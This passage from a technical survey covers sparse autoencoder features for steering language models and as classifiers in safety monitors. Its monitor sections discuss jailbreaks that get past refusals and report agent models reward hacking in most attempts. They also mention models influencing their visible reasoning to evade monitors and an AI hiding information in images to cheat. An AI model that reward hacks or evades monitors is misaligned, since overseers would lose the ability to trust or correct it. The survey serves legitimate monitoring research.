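Within the sweet spot, some features had the effects their labels suggest. Moving the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the "left-wing political ideologies" feature lowered it by 47%. But the pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the feature about immigration. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic calls such results off-target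 effects. They may not be specific to feature steering, since a limited test of steering with prompts found comparable effects on the abortion and immigration questions.

The best results came from two features labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance". Turning up either one tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. It did not lower accuracy on BBQ, whereas the neutrality feature may have lowered it slightly. A neutral-sounding label did not guarantee a neutral effect, however, as a third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24%.

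The researchers picked all 29 features based on the texts that activate them. They concluded that a feature's effect on the output need not match those texts.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

A feature in Gemma 2 shows how the mismatch can arise. It is active on the name of a month when a day comes before it, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered with it in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, the model wrote the digits of years. The feature detects a month that the model has just read, and its direction helps the model predict what comes next, which is usually a year. Chalnev and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, but they also found a feature that is active on "say" and makes "hello" more likely.

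Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this distinction into two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when the model's output layer is applied directly to that direction. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20. A high score means the feature activates on the same tokens its direction promotes, and they call such a feature an input feature.

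The output score comes from an experiment. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Features with a high score are output features. Computing the score takes only one run of the model per feature, because $P$ without steering is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

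A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 whose direction promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

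Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two sizes of Gemma 2. Few features scored high on both measures. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features the last third, while features in between mostly scored low on both. A feature with a low output score can still be useful, because the score only counts tokens that the direction promotes by itself and may miss a feature that works through later layers. The bridge feature that steered Claude came from its middle layer.

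Selecting features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens in each steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of this gain comes from using later layers, where the average was about 0.8 before any filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, since the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A fairer test needs a separate judge of whether the text contains the concept, which the AxBench benchmark provides.

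*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines methods that rank features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour and then steer with the top few. It reports that this approach was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. SAEs often split one concept among several features, so the top few may leave some of them out even when the ranking is good. Adding related features may improve the selection.

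### One feature can have several effects

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that one setting is not enough. Their grid varies the strength and compares steering with a single feature to steering with a set of features and with random directions.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's clearest case is a feature in Gemma 2 labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases in which a model points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Under moderate suppression the share fell to 61%, as expected from the label. But the model also began to speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. The text stayed as varied as normal text, so the change wasn't a breakdown. They conclude that the label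 describes the feature's usual activity but misses part of what its direction does. It is unclear how common such cases are. Steering a similar feature in Qwen3 switched the model to a contemplative voice, but mostly in repetitive text, and a screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen3 features found no other coherent switch.

The grid also showed that suppressing several features together can do damage even when suppressing each one alone seems harmless. In Qwen3, the researchers suppressed three features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the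 activations by about the same amount. Five other sets of three features never produced it in 360 answers, although they caused other kinds of damage. The harm therefore depends on the direction of the change to the activations as well as its size.

These experiments also showed that common checks for damage can miss it. Such checks flag very short answers and words repeated many times in a row. In one setting, a check of this kind flagged no answers, even though the variety of words had dropped to about a third of normal.

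### AxBench: why SAE steering ranked low

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with a dozen or so other methods. They took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the automatic labels of public SAE features for Gemma 2, so every concept had a matching feature. The steered model had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept in. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it addressed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

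$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while any rating of zero makes the score zero. Methods that introduce the concept but ruin the answer therefore score poorly. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths for each method and concept, and reported scores on the other half.

In AxBench's steering tests, SAE features averaged 0.165 and prompts 0.894. Among the top-down directions, difference-of-means vectors did better than SAE features, scoring 0.239. Two others did worse: directions from linear probes scored 0.098, and a version of Zou and colleagues' procedure, with pairs drawn at random rather than matched by concept, scored 0.127. AxBench therefore doesn't show that top-down directions generally steer better than SAE features.

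Wu and colleagues also used their labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept, and steered with that one instead. The average fell slightly, to 0.157. As the distinction between input and output features would suggest, choosing the best detector doesn't give the best feature for steering. The researchers also partly blamed the labels, which language models had written and often describe particular words rather than broader ideas.

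Arad and colleagues then repeated the SAE part of the benchmark on the larger Gemma 2 model, with and without a filter on output scores. The table combines their results with those from the original benchmark. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little compute, and ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues designed to learn a single direction for both detecting and steering.

| Method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
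| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, repeat without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, repeat, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered features with the original run. Their unfiltered features already scored much higher than the original ones, perhaps because they used a different judge and different instructions. Within their own run, filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also drops concepts whose features score badly, so the average covers fewer and presumably easier cases. It doesn't find better features for the dropped concepts, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer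 towards one of them.

### The May 2026 reversal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE features could match AxBench's LoRA scores. They changed where the labels came from and which features they tested.

Instead of asking a language model to describe each feature, they took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored how well each feature predicted each tag:

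$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ is the number of false alarms and $FN$ is the number of misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. This weighting suits the data because people often leave out tags that would apply but rarely add irrelevant ones.

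The researchers dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping each feature, and scored the answers using AxBench's three ratings and their harmonic mean. On several of the sites they used, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference and well above its difference-of-means vectors, but prompting did better.

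Jørgensen and Hansen's scoring differs less from AxBench's than their paper suggests. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept, though Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each feature as a departure. The newer paper did use 20 instructions per feature instead of 10 and averaged over repeated splits, which makes the choice of strength less noisy.

Better labels and easier concepts both seem to have contributed. Prompts also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the automatic labels, so the tags were easier targets for any method. But on the concept rating alone, feature steering nearly caught up with prompting, which it hadn't done with the automatic labels. The selected features also steered better than random ones when the researchers gave both groups their old automatic labels, so the selection found better features as well as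 better labels.

The output score made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. Without it, the procedure chooses features only by what activates them, much like the best-detector selection that failed in AxBench. This approach probably worked better here because AxBench required a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep just the 50 clearest matches on each site. Features that are active on nearly all posts about baseball, and on almost no others, may well be the ones that also make the model write about baseball.

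The two results are therefore compatible. AxBench found that a typical feature steers poorly towards its automatic label. The 2026 paper shows that SAEs also contain features that steer about as well as light fine-tuning, and that researchers can find them with labelled data. Neither paper shows how to tell whether a given concept has a feature that steers well. The 2026 paper's method failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so its good results may depend on the model or its SAEs.

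The judge's scoring was also somewhat noisy. With an ornithology feature turned up, Gemma described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept, which made the overall score 0.

### The Eiffel Tower and the search for the right strength

SAE steering did poorly in AxBench, but it worked in Golden Gate Claude. To find out why, researchers rebuilt the demo on Llama 3.1 8B, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge.

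The hard part was choosing the strength, because the right value depended on the prompt. The tower feature, from a middle layer, had a maximum activation of 4.77 on ordinary text. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked. Above 20, about four times the maximum, nearly every answer was gibberish, whereas Claude could still hold a conversation at ten times the maximum. The best strength on average was about half the typical length of an activation vector at that layer.

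Even at that strength, the steered model scored 0.44 on AxBench's scale, compared with 1.67 for a model prompted to mention the tower. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding a fixed amount did, without hurting fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective on Gemma. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering with eight tower features in four layers was only slightly better than steering with one.

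Some of the gap between the demo and AxBench could therefore come from clamping and from how the model samples its words. Claude's greater size or an unusually good feature could account for the rest. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it tested one concept on one small model. It suggests that no single strength will suit every prompt, so the best setting in a benchmark is a compromise between leaving some answers unaffected and making others incoherent.

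### Losses of capability

Steering can damage more than fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" to the model. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering reduces accuracy on questions with right answers.

The researchers tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and computes a new activation value for each feature. It steers with several features at once. They used 14 such requests to steer two Llama models as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

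| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 14 on the larger one. The drop depended on the request. On the smaller model, accuracy was 61% when the request was for concise answers and 32% when it was for humour. Combining Auto Steer with a prompt recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

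Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the marker that was supposed to introduce it, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. Some of the wrong answers may therefore not reflect lost knowledge. They are equally bad for a user, but they suggest that steering may have disrupted the model's writing as much as its grasp of the facts.

These losses are much larger than those in Anthropic's sweet spot, where MMLU accuracy barely moved. Anthropic varied the strength of one feature at a time, while Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer only at its default strength. Their results show what users get if they accept the default, but that strength may have been too high. A weaker setting might preserve more accuracy but change behaviour less.

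### SAE-Targeted Steering: measuring effects, then building a vector

All the methods above involve finding a feature whose direction already has the right effect. In SAE-Targeted Steering, Chalnev and colleagues instead use the SAE to measure what any steering vector does to the model's text, then construct a new vector that should have the effect they want.

To measure a vector's effects, they generate many short texts with and without steering. They then feed the texts back through the model and record the average activation of every SAE feature. The effects are the differences,

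$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(\mathbf{x})]$$

with one number for each feature. If a vector makes the model write about weddings, features that detect weddings go up. This is how the researchers found that the month feature produces years.

They repeated the measurement for 50,000 vectors, which they took from the feature directions of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map that predicts the effects of any vector $\mathbf{v}$:

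$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}M + \mathbf{b}$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix $M$ predicts the change in feature $j$. Among vectors of length 1, the one with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$ points along $M_j$. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ holds the changes that the map predicts regardless of the vector, mostly in features that are active on a large share of all text. To increase feature $j$ while counteracting those general changes, the researchers steer with

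$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\lVert M\mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

after scaling it to length 1. The formula doesn't explicitly hold the other features still. The researchers' explanation is that the measurements already account for side effects. They had set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that it worsened the model's predictions by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many features therefore got a lower strength, and its effect on any one feature came out smaller.

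They tested the method on nine topics with the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training. A language model rated each text for the topic and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. With each method at its best strength, the targeted vectors averaged 0.360, vectors from contrasting prompts 0.217, and plain feature directions 0.129. On the 9B model the gap was smaller. The targeted vectors averaged 0.338, the contrastive vectors 0.253, and the feature directions 0.218, and the contrastive vectors scored highest on four of the nine topics.

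Part of the advantage could be an artefact of the ratings. Even subtracting the second term alone raised the coherence score, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have wrongly rated as better writing. All the texts were only 32 tokens long, and none of the tasks involved a chatbot following instructions.

The method combines bottom-up and top-down steps. The SAE learns, without labels, a set of possible targets and how to detect them. A researcher then builds a dense steering vector for a chosen concept by regression on the model's behaviour, without needing to know how the model produces the effect.

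The London results show why it can help to separate these roles. In the 2B model, steering with the London feature's own direction scored 0.006, a vector from contrasting prompts scored 0.048, and the targeted vector scored 0.538. The feature's activation measured whether a text was about London well enough to guide building the targeted vector, even though the feature's direction was nearly useless for making the model write about the city.

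## Classifiers built on features

A feature like the one for London can be useful in a monitor even if its decoder direction is nearly useless for steering. A monitor reads activations without changing them, so it uses only the SAE's encoder.

The tool to beat is the linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run.

### How an SAE probe works

As with a linear probe, the researcher needs labelled texts. Building the classifier then takes four steps:

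1. Run the language model on each text and pass the activation $\mathbf{x}_t$ at every token through the SAE encoder, which gives the feature activations $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$.
2. Pool these over the text to get one number per feature. Researchers either keep the values at the last token or take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, $m_i = \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$.
3. Select a few features. A common method averages each feature over the positive texts and over the negative texts, and keeps the $k$ features whose two averages differ most.
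4. Fit a weight $v_i$ for each selected feature and a constant $c$, in the same way as for a linear probe:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = c + \sum_i v_i m_i$$

The monitor flags a text when $p$ exceeds a threshold, which the researcher sets according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

Only the units come from a bottom-up method. Researchers use labels to choose among the features and accuracy on new texts to validate the choice, without needing to know how the model computes any of it. The method also works with neurons in place of features, which bears on whether features are real parts of the model, a question discussed in a later section.

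Suppose an email company wants to flag requests to write scams. Selection leaves two features, labeled "scam emails" and "requests to write something", and fitting gives $z = 2m_1 + m_2 - 3$. The company flags any request with $p$ above 0.5, or equivalently $z$ above 0.

| Message | Scam, $m_1$ | Request, $m_2$ | $z$ | $p$ | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write an email saying the reader has won a prize and must pay a fee | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |
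| Write an email thanking my team | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |
| Is this email from my bank a scam? | 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.35 | No |
| A long article about prize scams | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes |

The article is a false alarm caused by the scam feature, which contributed 4 points while the request feature contributed none. Someone checking the monitor can find the word where the scam feature peaked and read the texts that most activate that feature. They can then change the rule to require both features. A linear probe might make the same mistake, but its thousands of weights apply to coordinates that have no individual meaning. A researcher can look for the texts that the probe scores highest, but those reflect one blended direction and don't reveal its separate parts.

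An SAE probe is more readable than an ordinary linear probe, but also more restricted. On a single token, as long as the same features stay active, $z$ is a linear function of the activation, so the SAE probe behaves like a linear probe built from only $k$ encoder vectors. It also can't use any information the SAE failed to capture. An SAE probe can therefore outperform an ordinary linear probe only if the restriction helps, by steering the fit away from accidental patterns in the training texts and towards concepts that still apply to new ones. Most of the experiments below test whether it does.

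### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported early experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. (Dictionary learning is the family of methods that includes SAEs.) They asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The researchers trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the classifiers used middle-layer activations from a small 18-layer model and from Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers tested the classifiers on several other synthetic datasets and one they called "human". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

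With max-pooling, the features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic datasets. On the human dataset, using only the last token worked better, and on Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the features. The features improved most on raw activations when the researchers had translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On those prompts, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations.

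The features also helped find a flaw in the data. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active on 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones, so the classifier had learned to treat formatting instructions as a sign of a safe request. Bricken and colleagues added three versions of such instructions to each of 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labelled nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The classifier trained on raw activations failed in the same way, so it had learned the same shortcut, but the researchers could not have identified the shortcut from its weights. When they looked for a weakness by inspecting its largest weights, they identified polite thanks instead, which caused far fewer misclassifications.

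Removing the formatting feature and retraining the classifier lowered scores on most of the test sets, because those sets had the same flaw, so a team that looked only at test scores would have put the feature back.

According to the note, results also depend on how the SAE was trained. Oversampling biology text in the SAE's training data improved the classifier on every dataset except the human one, and the 0.96 figure came from an SAE trained on a mix with 90% biology data. If the language model was trained on conversations with tags for the human and the assistant, the texts for the SAE and the classifier need those tags too. Both points weaken the argument that an SAE trained once can serve for any concept.

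Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the SAE's error, the part of the activation that the features leave out. This classifier did about as well as those trained on the features or the raw activations. They didn't investigate why, but suspected that the sparsity penalty makes features too weak, which leaves traces of each one in the error. They called raw activations a strong baseline, preferable wherever performance matters more than being able to interpret the classifier.

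### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used the last token's activation in Gemma 2 9B, built SAE probes from 16 or 128 features, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

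The researchers compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations to a few dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the main comparison, they selected the method that did best on validation data, scored it on the test data, and checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidate methods raised that score. This avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and claiming an improvement based on whichever does best on the test data.

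With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers hadn't expected features to help much there. They had more hope for four difficult conditions:

- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples;
- imbalanced classes, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the examples;
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples;
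- a shift between training and test texts, such as a translation or a change from historical figures to cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first two. In the other two, validation data is misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better.

In one failure, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" detected it with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, was active in every language that Templeton and colleagues tried. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" doesn't show whether a feature will activate in other languages.

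The researchers also tried removing irrelevant features. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, and kept only the top ones. This raised AUC by 0.024 on the living room task and 0.052 on a question-answering task, much less than the shift had lowered it.

Feature labels could also mislead anyone reading the classifier. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best feature for identifying headlines from the Obama years responded to strings of numbers.

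Like Bricken and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues found that features can expose bad data. One feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels, and on those examples the single feature did better than logistic regression. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human text from AI text because the AI samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries. It revealed the punctuation difference when the researchers ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at what it scored highest.

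They also had an explanation for why the 2024 note had favoured features. At the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets, and Anthropic's single task might have been one of these. Pooling could also have created a false advantage. Bricken and colleagues had taken the maximum of each feature over the text and, for a fair comparison, the maximum of each raw coordinate. But raw coordinates have no special status, so their maxima mean little. A better baseline learns which tokens to look at:

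$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_u}}$$

An attention probe uses one vector, $\mathbf{v}$, to score each token for the concept and another, $\mathbf{q}$, to set how much that token counts. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared max-pooled SAE probes with last-token baselines, the SAE probes did better 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention.

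An SAE probe will occasionally help on a new task. Across eight SAE designs from two years of research, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though the study doesn't rule out that better SAEs could do more.

### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on a task closer to safety. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, they tried to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. A request counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals.

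The training set combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another, with four jailbreaks added to some of the harmful requests. The shifted test set used different datasets and two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmful-looking prompts that ask for something innocent, such as synonyms for the words in a dangerous request. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the shifted test set 3,850. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

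| Classifier | Texts like the training data | Shifted test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| SAE probe, 5 to 50 features | Near-perfect | Small but persistent gap below the linear probe |
| Best single feature, SAE fine-tuned on chats | Below the linear probe | Below it, though close in some cases |
| Best single feature, original SAE | Below the linear probe | Worse than with the fine-tuned SAE |

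Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse for the shifted set. They thought harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. They expected a sparse probe to pick out those concepts and a dense probe to pick up irrelevant information as well.

The team tried several ways to improve the SAEs' results. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team fine-tuned them on such conversations, which helped considerably but not enough. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAEs' training data made no clear difference, whereas adding biology text did in Anthropic's experiments. Max-pooling gave only a small advantage, perhaps because Gemma gathers information about the request at the marker that closes the user's turn.

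The team also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstructions. These generally did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

SAEs did help prepare the data. In an early version, one of the best single features responded to question marks, which worked as a signal because the harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the main test. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned these shortcuts and generalised worse. The team thought other methods would probably have found the differences eventually, given what Kantamneni and colleagues had managed with logistic regression.

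### The argument under the post

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned whether this was a test of SAEs at all. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features with nothing missing, sparse probes on those features might not generalise much better than linear probes. The experiment tests a broader claim, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts people can understand. Marks thought this claim was worth testing and valued the negative result, but took it as a limit on interpretability more broadly, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

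Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the probing result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. But detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, Nanda wrote, "that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but he thought a larger gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. In the post, the team concedes part of Marks's point, saying it had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar texts.

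Nanda's answer is enough for someone choosing a monitor, but the comparison is weak evidence about how well SAEs decompose a model, because the labels come from a benchmark and not from the model. A reader of the post pointed out that the model might use a concept that almost matches the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then still lose to a probe fitted to the benchmark. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse. The slight loss from using reconstructions is better evidence against the SAEs, because it doesn't depend on sparse probes being a good idea.

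Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features the classifier may use. The pruning by o1 was roughly this, with modest gains. Marks's example was a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and wrongly relies on gender. Researchers had removed the features related to gender without labelled data that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender would have required. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks took that to mean the task had been easier than expected, but still thought features could help where no suitable data exists. One person replied that they doubted this happens much in practice, since a team could create a lot of data with the effort that interpretability takes.

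Marks also argued in this exchange that using a probe only as a classifier, without looking at the direction it found, isn't interpretability. On that view, the linear probe's win is evidence against features but not evidence for top-down interpretability. Zou and colleagues would presumably give it some credit for the win, since finding a direction that tracks a concept is the first half of their method.

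Smith and colleagues went on to put less effort into SAEs, a decision that a later section takes up.

### Rakuten's detector of personal data

The best-documented case of a company using an SAE probe came later in 2025, at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built and calls it the first known use of SAEs in a business's guardrails for a language model.

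The detector reads the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same message alongside the model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes the smaller model's layer-12 activations, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) assigns each token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none. Features aren't pooled across tokens, because the filter has to identify which words to remove. A random forest is much harder to interpret than the two-feature example above. Goodfire describes the features the forest uses as very interpretable but doesn't report results on that.

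Rakuten could not use its customers' personal data for training, so the team trained everything on synthetic messages and then tested on real ones. In that test the SAE probes missed less personal data than any of the probes on raw activations, including attention probes. This was the kind of shift in which Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team had found features no help. Goodfire was surprised too, and suggested several reasons:

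- The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests.
- The SAE was relatively small, so it may have split concepts less finely.
- The task was to classify tokens and not whole prompts.
- Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

The language may matter a good deal, because on English-only data from the training distribution the raw-activation probes did better.

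As a conventional alternative, the team fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a company can add many more probes to the same small model at almost no extra cost.

The detector scored 96% on F1 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms), compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. It was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 at comparable accuracy. This saving comes from probing a small model, and applies equally whether the probe uses SAE features or raw activations.

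Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. On a marketing page about the project, it gives the saving as 15 to 500 times and invites readers to ask about its product. The research post reports the baseline that beat Goodfire's method, which adds some credibility, but nobody outside the two companies can repeat a test on Rakuten's private messages. The case shows that an SAE probe can be good enough to deploy, and that features may help when the training data is synthetic and the language is unusual.

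### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

A year later, Goodfire built monitors for reward hacking without using SAE features. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents.

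The researchers found an internal signal by taking the difference of means between simple synthetic examples of code, which is the standard way to build a dense steering vector. They also trained activation probes for detection. The probes caught some cases that a language model had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and they worked on data well beyond their training data. Catching these missed cases matters more now that some models can influence what their visible reasoning shows.

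To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in images to cheat at a task. Researchers label SAE features the same way, though this direction was found top-down. The method has the same weakness here, because passages about cheating only show that the direction responds to the idea of cheating. They don't show whether a model "knows" that it is cheating, but a monitor that detects real attempts doesn't depend on that.

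### What production monitors use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed descriptions of monitors for their main models. These monitors use raw activations and the judgements of language models, not SAE features. Other monitors may exist that nobody has described.

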